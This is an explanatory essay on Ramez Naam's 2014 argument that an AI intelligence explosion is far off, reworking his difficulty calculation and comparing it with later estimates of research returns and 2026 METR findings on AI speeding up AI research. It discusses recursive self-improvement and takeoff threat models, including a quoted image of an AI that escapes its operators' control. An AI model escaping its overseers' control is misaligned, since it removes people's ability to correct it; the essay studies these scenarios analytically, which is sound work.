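# Ramez Naam's 2014 essay "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears" and how it has aged

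## What Naam argued, and the idea he was answering

In February 2014 the science fiction writer Ramez Naam published *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* as a guest post on the blog of fellow novelist Charles Stross. The essay is about the technological Singularity, the idea that machines smarter than people will one day take over invention, after which progress will speed up and no one's predictions about the future will hold. Naam thought this was a long way off. He also thought that such machines would not rapidly outpace humanity by improving themselves, because each gain in intelligence would be harder to achieve than the last.

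Naam was an unlikely sceptic. His novels *Nexus* and *Crux* feature neural implants, brain-to-brain communication and uploading (copying a person's brain into a computer and running it there), and he taught at Singularity University, a Californian organisation that runs courses on fast-moving technologies. He wrote that people tended to assume he expected a Singularity in his lifetime.

### The intelligence explosion

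The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the core of the idea in a 1965 paper, which History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* identifies as its source. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, this machine could design a better machine than any human could, and that machine could design one better still. The result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

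The argument leaves out how much better each new machine would be than the one that designed it, and how long the design would take. The improvement could be a doubling or a hundredth of a per cent, and the work could take an afternoon or thirty years. Nearly everything written since about the intelligence explosion, including Naam's essay, is an attempt to estimate those two quantities.

In 1993, Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and mathematician at San Diego State University, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He opened with a forecast: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." He added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based the forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He thought it could happen in four ways: computers that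 "wake up", large networks that do the same, human-computer interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain.

Vinge based his argument about speed on evolution. Natural selection tests an idea by letting animals live or die. Humans can run the test in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals. Vinge saw no reason why these machines would not create more intelligent successors "on a still-shorter time scale", and he thought the whole change might come "in the blink of an eye". Naam set out to refute these passages. He admired Vinge but called the scenario "almost certainly wrong".

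People who argue about this distinguish between a soft takeoff and a hard takeoff by the speed of the change. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, described a soft takeoff as one that lasts years, with a beginning and end that people might still dispute afterwards. He described a hard takeoff as one that happens without obvious warning in a very short time, perhaps under 100 hours. The novelist William Hertling, who answered Naam in the same month, used "hard takeoff" for a change that takes minutes, days or weeks. A hard takeoff is also called "FOOM", a slang word meant to sound like the event.

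Vinge was less certain of a Singularity than his critics sometimes suggest. In *Singularity*, a message to a mailing list, Vinge (1998) ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome, but he ranked no Singularity at all second, because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of large software. By 2005 he had a mock law for that case: the most that software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so every tenfold improvement in computers brings the same small gain. Naam's objection is similar, but Vinge feared that the difficulty would stop people from ever building the first superhuman machine, whereas Naam expected it to slow the machine down once it began building others.

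### Where the debate stood by 2014

Naam was joining an argument that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had been having since late 2008, first on a blog and then face to face in 2011. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared human research to a bond whose owner spends the interest, because the brain doing the research stays the same however much it discovers. An AI that rewrites its own thinking reinvests the interest. He argued that such a loop will almost always either peter out or "go FOOM", since a soft takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book that collects the exchange, Hanson objected that dozens of factors usually grow together and that the total usually comes out as ordinary exponential growth. He added that it is easy to build a model that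 grows to infinity by picking two factors that speed each other up and leaving out diminishing returns.

Yudkowsky clarified that a takeoff lasting two years would be enough for his argument; it did not need to happen in a week. By Vinge's definitions, a two-year takeoff is already soft. This matters for judging Naam, because even a perfect proof that a near-instant takeoff will not happen would leave much of what worried Yudkowsky unanswered.

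In the technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) stated the disagreement more precisely. He wrote that the key question was the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement an AI gets by using its latest improvement to keep improving itself. He illustrated the point with the first nuclear reactor, built from uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction dies away if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, and grows if the average is more than one. The size of the excess determines whether it grows gently or explosively, as in a bomb.

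He sketched three corresponding cases. In the "fizzle", a steady gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so an AI that invests an amount of work *w* gets back only log(*w*), and reinvesting that return gets it log(*w* + log(*w*)). With base-10 logarithms, an investment of 1,000 units returns 3, and adding those 3 to the investment raises the return to only about 3.001, so growth stalls almost immediately. In the "combustion", AIs join a large economy of other minds and growth speeds up gradually, with each machine contributing only a small fraction of the total. The "explosion" is the only case in which one system reinvests fast enough to leave everyone else behind.

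Naam's essay does not fall neatly into any of these. His argument about difficulty is a milder form of the one behind the fizzle. But the future he described, with smart machines taking jobs alongside human engineers and technology advancing tremendously, looks much more like the combustion. (Yudkowsky's fizzle ends with AIs that are not worth the cost of building.)

### The essay's claims

Naam made seven claims. Some are arguments, whose quality doesn't depend on what happens later, and others are forecasts, which later events can support or refute.

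1. Making a mind more intelligent gets harder faster than linearly (argument). Naam's model is computational chemistry, where computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s and the exact simulation of molecules remains out of reach for all but the smallest systems. A short calculation, in which difficulty grows as the square of intelligence, turns this into a self-improving AI whose gains shrink at every step.
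2. Superhuman intelligences already work on improving themselves, and none has run away (argument). He means corporations, above all Intel, which used its own processors to design better ones.
3. The first smarter-than-human AI will not come close to matching the people who made it (forecast). Naam counts everyone behind the hardware too, down to the metallurgists, and arrives at tens or hundreds of thousands of minds. The new machine might get "good job offers" from such organisations. It would not take over the world.
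4. Nobody knows how to build strong AI (argument). This is Naam's term for a digital mind with general, human-level reasoning, which he largely equates with a sentient one. Decades of theories had produced nothing that resembled sentience.
5. Nobody has much reason to build it (argument, with a forecast attached). Customers want a car that drives well and has no opinions about where to go. Naam therefore expected better search engines and capable assistants with only the semblance of a mind.
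6. Ethical questions would slow the research "tremendously" (forecast). Once a program might be sentient, switching it off might be murder, and he doubted that investors or universities would want to deal with that.
7. Uploading is possible but harder than enthusiasts think (forecast). Naam expected computers fast enough to run a human brain in real time by roughly 2035 to 2040. He saw no way to scan a brain in enough detail without destroying it, and he expected the first copies to have something wrong with them.

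The essay's title is about when the Singularity will arrive, but Naam's points about difficulty, corporations and the first AI's many makers are about how fast things would move after someone builds a machine smarter than a person. A reader could accept all of them and still expect such a machine within ten years. Hertling came close to this position. He agreed that there would be no hard takeoff, but thought the Singularity was nearer than Naam did. The case for "further" rests on the missing theory, the missing incentive, the ethics and the problems with uploading.

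Naam also gave no year. He did not see a Singularity coming "for quite a long time", which is hard to judge against Vinge's outer limit of 2030. But his claims about incentives and what companies would build are specific enough to test.

Naam still thought machine minds were possible. Vinge had mentioned the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, who doubted that a machine could think at all, but Naam did not share their doubts. He wrote that "nothing about neuroscience, computation, or philosophy prevents" building such minds, because a brain is matter and other matter could do the same work. He granted that digital minds would be a very big deal even if they could not make themselves more intelligent.

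### The quarrel over the word

He would not call it a Singularity, though. Erik Sofge had called Naam a "Singularity skeptic" in a Popular Science article, *The End Is A.I*. That label led George Dvorsky, a writer at the science and science fiction site io9, to invite Naam to a debate, *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* In it, Naam said that a singularity in mathematics is a divide-by-zero moment, when a value jumps from finite to infinite. A machine twice as smart as a human could not suddenly make itself infinitely smart, so he thought the word was far too grand.

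Dvorsky answered, "No one is claiming that." He said the worry was about a climb from nothing to something very high in a fairly short time. Naam replied that people should then stop using the word "Singularity". He also complained that people were presenting the Singularity as the answer to illness, poverty and climate change, in a way that struck him as close to religion. Dvorsky, who preferred "intelligence explosion" anyway, agreed that it was time to retire "Singularity".

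Dvorsky was mostly right about the history. In 1993, Vinge defined the Singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded", which is a statement about prediction. In his 2005 talk, he said it was "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". Yudkowsky also said in 2008 that he was not predicting a curve that literally reaches infinity in a finite time.

The infinity in Naam's argument does follow from Vinge's "still-shorter time scale", if the phrase is taken literally and the process continues forever. Suppose that the first machine takes a year to build its successor, that each later generation takes half as long as the one before, and that every generation is better by the same proportion. The times add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, a sum that never passes 2. Within two years there would be infinitely many generations, and intelligence would grow without limit, which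 is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Nobody in the debate believed that the process would run forever. The two sides disagreed about how far it would go before physical limits stopped it, and showing that the curve never reaches infinity does very little to settle that.

### The texts and the replies

The essay exists in more than one version. The blog SelfAwarePatterns quoted the opening of the original on 15 February 2014, when it began by asking whether a Singularity was "imminent". Naam soon followed it on Stross's blog with "Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye", which presented a graph by a reader, Paul Baumbart, of how an AI's intelligence would grow under different assumptions about difficulty. He later put an updated version of the first essay on his own site, with Baumbart's graph worked in and a new opening question, whether AI is a threat. (The copy there has also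 acquired two stray sentences, on "early platforms" and "anonymous operations", that read like advertising and are almost certainly not his.)

One revision to the essay changes its argument. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the original wording, in which an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor "only 70% as intelligent as itself". In the updated version, the successor is 40% more intelligent than its maker, and the later gains shrink.

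In the main replies, Hertling disputed the obstacles to strong AI, Dvorsky thought powerful AI could be dangerous without being sentient or humanlike, and Gwern attacked the argument from difficulty premise by premise.

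## The calculation behind the claim that self-improvement slows down

Naam's argument about difficulty starts from chemistry. Exact simulation is infeasible for most molecules, so chemists use approximations. The fastest and least accurate of these scale as N^2, so a system twice as large takes four times as much computing. Naam supposed, "by analogy", that designing intelligence is also an N^2 problem, so that a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design.

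In chemistry, N measures the size of the system, but Naam never specified what it measures in a mind. He also had no data showing that the exponent is 2 rather than 1.2 or 5. His example is therefore based on a guess. It is still worth following closely because he got the arithmetic wrong the first time, and the corrected version contains an assumption that matters more than the exponent.

### From 70% to 40%

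In the original wording, the successor was only 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it. That figure fits a rule that designers can reach only the square root of their own intelligence, since the designer's intelligence was 2 and the square root of 2 is 1.41, about 70% of 2. But under that rule the human team, whose intelligence is 1 on this scale, could only have built an AI of 1, and the example begins with the team building an AI of 2. Naam had in effect divided by the square root of 2 where he needed to multiply.

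In the updated essay, the first gain is 40%, the second is 19%, and the process levels off at "an overall doubling". Naam gave no formula there. The following reconstruction reproduces his numbers, though he may have reached them another way.

Suppose that reaching intelligence *I* takes *I*^*k* units of work, where *k* is the difficulty exponent (2 in Naam's example). The makers have intelligence 1, and in one round of work they build an AI of intelligence 2, which costs 2^*k* units. An AI of intelligence *I* works *I* times as fast as the makers did, so in a round of the same length it does *I* × 2^*k* units. The most intelligent successor it can afford is then:

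next = 2 × (current)^(1/*k*)

With *k* = 2, successive AIs have intelligences of 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, so the gains are 41%, 19% and 9%. The sequence levels off at 4, double the intelligence of the first AI, because twice the square root of 4 is 4.

The ceiling for any *k* above 1 is 2^(*k*/(*k*−1)), which is 2.83 for *k* = 3, 8 for *k* = 1.5 and 2,048 for *k* = 1.1. Even when *k* = 1.1, difficulty grows faster than linearly and each percentage gain is smaller than the one before, as Naam described. Yet after ten rounds the AI is about 140 times as intelligent as the team that built the first one. Self-improvement without a runaway can therefore double intelligence or raise it a thousandfold, depending on the value of *k*, which nobody had measured.

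### Baumbart's graph

Gwern quotes the caption of Baumbart's graph from Naam's follow-up post. The caption defines intelligence as "ability to do A.I. R&D" and assumes that an entity of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. The reconstruction above starts from that assumption. Naam concluded from the graph that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway, and in the updated essay he made an exception for difficulty "very close" to linear.

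Intelligence has no agreed units, so an exponent of 2 means nothing until someone fixes the scale. Baumbart's caption does this with a definition under which an AI of intelligence 2 does research twice as fast as an AI of intelligence 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how the choice of scale affects apparent growth, using the example of Elo ratings in chess, which are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady pace in Elo points, which is exponential growth on the more basic measure.

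Naam's lowest curve was for exponential difficulty, where each additional unit of intelligence multiplies the work by a constant. He thought this case "not at all unlikely", since finding the exact shortest route through many cities (the travelling salesman problem) and modelling quantum systems are both exponentially hard. Gwern quotes him as then writing that the superintelligence "does ascend" under exponential difficulty. This contradicts his argument, so Naam presumably left out a "not".

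Naam added that the curves left out the general improvement of computers over time but included any better hardware the AI designed for itself.

### Gwern's objections

Gwern was responding to the original wording. His most direct objection was that an AI never has to build something worse than itself, because it can copy itself with almost no effort and get a successor that is 100% as intelligent. This objection no longer applies to the corrected version, in which every successor is better than its maker.

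It doesn't address his complaint about computing power. Each AI in Naam's calculation gets the same amount of computing for each round. Gwern pointed out that one could equally say that each doubling of intelligence takes more computing than the last, so an AI has to obtain more to reach the next one. In the reconstruction, the ceiling on the AI's intelligence comes from the limit on how much work is done in each round. For *k* = 2, the ceiling equals the number of units of work that the makers do in one round, which is 4. Ten times as many computers would raise it to 40, and so would letting each round last ten times as long.

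Gwern also thought Naam had misused complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with its size. The results that make problems look hardest are about finding perfect solutions in the worst possible cases. Naam had used finding the shortest route through many cities as an example of exponential difficulty, but Gwern noted that by 2007 there was a known route through 1,904,711 of the world's cities and towns within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. This is a good reply to Naam's follow-up post but a weaker one to his N^2 example, because he had taken N^2 from the approximate methods and had warned that an approximate answer may be wrong, which matters for an AI redesigning its own mind.

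His remaining points were about how much a limited gain would matter. A small edge can decide a contest. Going by their chess ratings, the 2016 program Komodo would be expected to take 94% of the points against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and Gwern calculated that it would therefore win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Brains also seem to have diminishing returns. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but is nowhere near 11 times as good at catching mice. Yet humans, with about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, took over the planet. Gwern concluded that a finite limit on intelligence is not reassuring if it is far above the human level. He compared this to a runaway train, which doesn't have to approach the speed of light before it "escapes its operators' control".

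Naam's correction doesn't answer this objection, though it does give a figure for the limit. If *k* were 2 and the rounds were fixed, an AI that stopped at four times its makers' ability would be formidable but probably not godlike. The example also favors the AI, because it begins with a machine twice as capable as its entire team, whereas Naam expected the first smarter-than-human AI to fall far short of that. The comparison with brains is suggestive, but much of what humans did with their neurons depended on keeping what earlier generations had learned, and the AIs in Naam's calculation can't do that.

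### What happens when research accumulates

In the reconstruction, every AI builds its successor from scratch. The AI of intelligence 2 does 8 units of work to produce one of intelligence 2.83. That one then does 11.3 units to produce one of 3.36, even though 8 of those units have already been done. Real researchers start from their predecessors' code and results, so they have to do only the remaining work.

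If the AIs keep the earlier research and the rest of the example stays the same, there is no ceiling. The first AI is built on 4 units of research. In the next round it adds 8, for a total of 12, whose square root is 3.46. The next two rounds bring the AI to 5.09 and 6.80. It passes Naam's ceiling in the second round and continues to gain a little less than 2 per round. The percentage gains still shrink, from 73% to 47% to 34%, so he was right that each proportional improvement is harder to get.

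The same reasoning works without separate rounds. Let *A* be the AI's intelligence. The research behind it totals *A*^*k*, and new research arrives at rate *A*, because a more intelligent AI works proportionally faster. A little calculus then gives the speed at which intelligence rises:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(2−*k*) / *k*

For *k* = 2, the right-hand side is always one half, so intelligence grows along a straight line. For *k* = 1, growth is exponential. For *k* below 1, growth speeds up so much that intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date. No value of *k* produces a ceiling. Ord cautions that this is a by-product of the simple power law, and that more flexible equations can easily produce a ceiling. The result therefore shows only that difficulty growing as the square of intelligence doesn't create a ceiling by itself, and real AI may still have a limit.

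If the work instead grows exponentially, as *e*^*A* (multiplying by about 2.7 for each unit of intelligence), keeping the old research still removes the ceiling, but it hardly helps. Climbing from an intelligence of 2 to one of 10 takes more than 300 rounds, compared with five under the square law. This is essentially Yudkowsky's "fizzle", and it is the strongest form of Naam's argument. To support it, he would have needed evidence that research ability itself gets exponentially harder to increase, rather than evidence about the difficulty of an exact calculation in quantum mechanics.

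### Doublings that get longer or shorter

Researchers now usually ask the question in terms of doublings. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) considered a case in which AI does all AI research and the stock of computers stays fixed, so every improvement must come from software. They defined the returns to software research, *r*, as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Like Baumbart, they measured software by its effect on the ability to do more research, so a change counts as a doubling if it helps as much as running twice as many copies of the AI.

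The value *r* is the reciprocal of Naam's exponent, *k*. If the research behind an AI is *A*^*k*, doubling the research multiplies *A* by 2^(1/*k*), which is 1/*k* of a doubling. In Naam's N^2 case, *k* is 2, so *r* is 0.5.

Eth and Davidson explained the tipping point with an imaginary laboratory that produces only papers. It starts with one artificial researcher who writes a paper a month. After two months, the two papers have made the software efficient enough for the same computers to run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers, the two researchers need 3 months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need 4.5 months. Progress slows because the number of researchers doubles each time while the number of papers needed triples.

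Now suppose the number of papers needed for each doubling rises by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5. Discoveries still get harder, but the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. Their total approaches 8 months but never passes it, however many doublings there are. In theory, the laboratory becomes infinitely productive at the end of the eighth month. Under Naam's square law, the number of papers needed would quadruple each time, and the doublings would take 2, 4 and 8 months.

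The table sets his calculation beside the version in which research accumulates.

| Difficulty exponent *k* | Returns *r* | Ceiling if every AI starts from scratch (makers = 1) | Growth if research accumulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 2.83 | as the square root of time |
| 2 (Naam) | 0.5 | 4 | in a straight line |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 8 | as the square of time |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 2,048 | as the tenth power of time |
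| 1 | 1 | none | exponential |
| below 1 | above 1 | none | faster than exponential, with a vertical asymptote |

Naam and his critics could agree on the whole table and still disagree about which row describes the real world. Measurements could settle that, but in 2014 almost nobody had tried to make them.

Progress can slow down and still be very fast. Eth and Davidson describe a case where *r* = 0.7, the first doubling takes a month, and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last. They call this a fizzle, even though AI software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If Naam's straight line also doubles in the first month, it gives a thirteenfold improvement in a year. Most of this improvement comes from the assumed starting speed, and Eth and Davidson chose one month mainly for illustration. But an exponent describes only how the speed changes, and Naam did not estimate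 the starting speed.

The simple formula also overestimates the AI's progress because it assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. In practice, people (and presumably AIs) working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. Ord traces the usual way of handling this to the economist Charles Jones, whose 1995 model of growth has one term for ideas becoming harder to find and another for this duplication. If doubling the number of researchers raised output by only 41%, for instance, *k* would have to be below 0.5 rather than below 1 for growth to accelerate towards an asymptote.

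### How long each round takes

Everything so far has left out the time it takes to turn a discovery into a working successor. Hertling (2014) raised this in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, within weeks of Naam's first post. He imagined an AI that runs on 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas to try for improving itself. Each idea needs 10 hours of training and 2 hours of tests, partly to check that nothing else has broken. The trials take 1.4 years if run one after another, and the AI can't easily run many at once because it already fills 10,000 computers. This was one of his reasons for agreeing with Naam that there would be no hard takeoff.

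Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, turned the point into a theorem in August 2026. He calls the time it takes to complete one pass through the feedback loop the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some positive minimum, only a finite number of generations fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total improvement is also finite, however large the individual improvements become. The vertical asymptote in the last row of the table appears only because the equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every discovery instantly made the AI smarter.

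To get the asymptote back, the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough. Halving it at every round would do, but if the hundredth round takes a hundredth as long as the first and the thousandth a thousandth, the times still add up to infinity. The size of the improvements matters much less. In one example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an AI adds less to its ability each round, but its ability still reaches infinity in a finite time because the rounds shorten quickly enough.

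Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving how a model is trained takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but that loop affects only a small part of what makes it good at research and would probably soon run out of improvements. Eth and Davidson recognised training time as an obstacle and thought that better algorithms could keep shortening it. That could work for a good while but not forever, and their laboratory would need it to work forever because its sixteenth doubling takes less than a day.

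Naam could have used this to strengthen his argument. It rules out the literal Singularity, in which Vinge's ever-shorter generations run on to infinity, without assuming anything about how hard intelligence is to design. Even if difficulty grew only linearly, so that the AI doubled its intelligence in every round, its intelligence would never become infinite if each round took the same amount of time.

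Self-improvement in rounds of fixed length could still take an AI a very long way. Suppose an AI's ability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of its current value. As a continuous process, this would reach infinity after one unit of time. With fixed rounds it never does, but it still goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth round. Ord shows that a loop with fixed rounds grows this way, faster than exponentially but without an asymptote, whenever the gain per round grows faster than in proportion to ability. He finds it plausible that AI research will speed up as machines take over from people, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and level off at some high ceiling.

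He thinks even an acceleration that stopped early could be dangerous. If AI made research only ten times as fast and the curve kept its present shape, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

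## What has been learned since 2014 about AI improving AI

Naam had no measurements of *k*, so he supported his argument about difficulty with examples from outside AI research. Two of them, protein folding and the chipmaker Intel, are much easier to judge now than in 2014. Researchers have also begun to estimate *k*, and by late 2026 AI models were doing enough of the work at AI companies for outsiders to try to measure the effect.

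### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Naam listed protein folding among the problems that had stayed hard despite far faster computers. He blamed the amount of computation needed for exact simulation, which has to solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics.

In 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, got round this with a system called AlphaFold 2. It entered the system in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median score was about 92 out of 100, and a score of around 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined over half a century, and it predicts shapes without solving the Schrödinger equation.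 For each new protein, it also uses the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one often needs a matching change at the other. The network turns these clues into a three-dimensional shape and refines it over several passes. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

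The amount of computation needed for an exact simulation was therefore a poor guide to the amount needed for a useful answer, as Gwern had argued in objecting to Naam's use of complexity theory. Naam allowed for approximate methods but expected the fast ones to be the least accurate, whereas AlphaFold is both fast and accurate.

The shortcut depended on 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over decades, though, and no comparable collection of superhuman minds exists for an AI to learn from. AlphaFold also leaves parts of the original problem unsolved. It usually predicts one fixed shape, while many proteins switch between several or have no stable shape, and its predictions reveal little about how the chain folds. Establishing how drugs behave inside the body, another of Naam's examples, still takes years of clinical trials.

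### Intel and Moore's law

Intel's processors run the software that engineers use to design the next processors. Naam pointed out that this loop had helped drive Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but had not sped up the doublings.

The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated how many researchers it took to keep up that pace in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. By this measure, each doubling took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

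This supports Naam's claim that every gain is harder than the last, but not his N^2 example. Over those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. Each doubling of research effort produced roughly five doublings of the transistor count, which makes *r* about 5 and *k* about 0.2. Eth and Davidson give similar values of *r* for the cost of computing, about 7 for hardware historically and about 5 for graphics processors from 2006 to 2022. They warn that these may be too high, because some of the improvement came from factories gaining experience and growing larger.

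Intel's loop did not run away, despite such a low *k*, because people still did most of the research, and their effective number grew by only about 7% a year. If the chips had done all of it, each doubling of the chip would also have doubled the workforce. If the first doubling took two years, the next would have taken about 14 months and the one after that 8, and the whole infinite series would have fit into less than five years. (In practice, new factories take years to build, so the doublings could never have come that fast.) Intel's steady doublings are therefore good evidence about machines that help a slowly growing human workforce, but weak evidence about machines that replace it.

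The same goes for Naam's other corporations. A company can hire more engineers, but it can't make a thousand copies of its best one.

### One machine against its many makers

Hertling also pointed to copying in response to the forecast that the first smarter-than-human AI would fall far short of the tens or hundreds of thousands of people behind it. He agreed with Naam about the first machine, but used chess to illustrate what many copies could do. Since 2005, he wrote, chess software on ordinary computers had been able to beat the strongest human players. He guessed that there were at most a few thousand very strong players, while millions of computers, perhaps hundreds of millions, could run the best program. Together, the computers could play far more good chess than people could.

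Hertling's imagined AI needed 10,000 computers, so copying it had to wait for better hardware. He reasoned that, by Moore's law, it would need 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty, allowing a single AI to become "an entire civilization of that AI". The wait would now be shorter, because training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. A company that has just finished training a model can use the same machines to run many copies. Eth and Davidson expect that, soon after AI can do all AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more artificial researchers than there are leading human ones.

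Hertling's chess example proves less than he wanted, because a million copies of a chess program can win a million games but can't combine to play one game a million times better. Research falls between these two cases, since some experiments can run side by side and others have to wait for earlier results. Still, Naam compared one machine with everyone who contributed to it, and a company would have little reason to run only one. An AI also wouldn't have to match the metallurgists to improve its own software, because it could use the chips they had already helped make.

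Hertling's argument about testing has held up better. His estimate that testing 1,000 ideas would take 1.4 years assumed that every trial needs all the AI's computers. If trials on a hundredth of the computers were just as informative, testing them would take five days. AI companies do test ideas on small models first. But some improvements appear only at large scale, and Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that if many improvements are like that, progress on a fixed stock of computers might be much slower.

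### Estimates of how fast the work grows

Eth and Davidson took their main estimate of *r* from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch looked at computer vision, where the computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. It measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers touching on both computer vision and deep learning. It then compared the growth in efficiency with the growth in research effort and got an *r* of 1.4, which means a *k* of about 0.7. On that estimate, difficulty rises more slowly than linearly.

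Epoch's 5th-to-95th percentile range for *r* is 0.8 to 2.4, which corresponds to a *k* of about 1.25 down to 0.4, so the data are compatible with either a slowdown or an acceleration. Naam's *k* of 2 is above this range, and above the central estimate for every other field that Eth and Davidson list.

| What improved | Returns *r* | Difficulty exponent *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.25 |
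| Linear programming (a standard optimisation method) | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Computer vision, training efficiency | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training), data efficiency | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a kind of logic puzzle) | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Naam's N^2 example | 0.5 | 2 |

Eth and Davidson's own guess of *r* for AI software as a whole is higher, roughly 1 to 4. They reason that efficiency figures miss new abilities, and that refinements made after the main training run multiply the gains. Each of these two factors might double *r*.

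A count of authors is a crude measure of research, and the vision figures measure the computing needed to train a system, whereas the growth of a population of AI researchers depends on the computing needed to run one. A more serious weakness is that the researchers' computing power was growing too. Eth and Davidson note that the computing used to train the largest systems has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If extra computing accounts for half of past progress, then *r* for a growing AI workforce on a fixed stock of computers would be 0.7 at most and *k* at least 1.4, and progress would fizzle. Doubling *r* to allow for new abilities would bring it back to 1.4, so the answer depends on two corrections that nobody has measured well.

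Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) set out a newer model, which builds on Jones's two terms, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* As Ord describes it, *A* is the computational efficiency of an AI that is already as good at research as a person. A company that devotes an amount of computing *C* to research then has *C* × *A* researchers, and efficiency rises at a rate proportional to:

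(*C* × *A*)^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here λ is 1 if no work is duplicated and lower if some is, while β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, β equals *k*. With *C* fixed, growth approaches a vertical asymptote if λ is greater than β. The AIs in this model get cheaper to run but never more intelligent. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound because real AIs could also work on becoming smarter.

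In this equation, computers matter only for running researchers, but researchers also need them for experiments. If researchers can't easily substitute for computing, a million extra researchers would mostly be waiting for computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by applying two models to the same data from four AI companies for 2014 to 2024. In the basic model, researchers could readily substitute for computing, but in the second, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they could hardly do so at all.

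### What AI was doing for AI research in 2026

More direct evidence came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

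That estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's tentative guess was that AI help caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without that help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that the acceleration was not explained by faster growth in the computing power used for training.

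Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions.

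The finding covers tasks with clear answers, and much of research isn't like that. The time horizon, METR's best-known measure, has a similar limit. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. On METR's original plot that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the plot with far longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. A longer horizon doesn't by itself show how much AI speeds up research. The models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The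 models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

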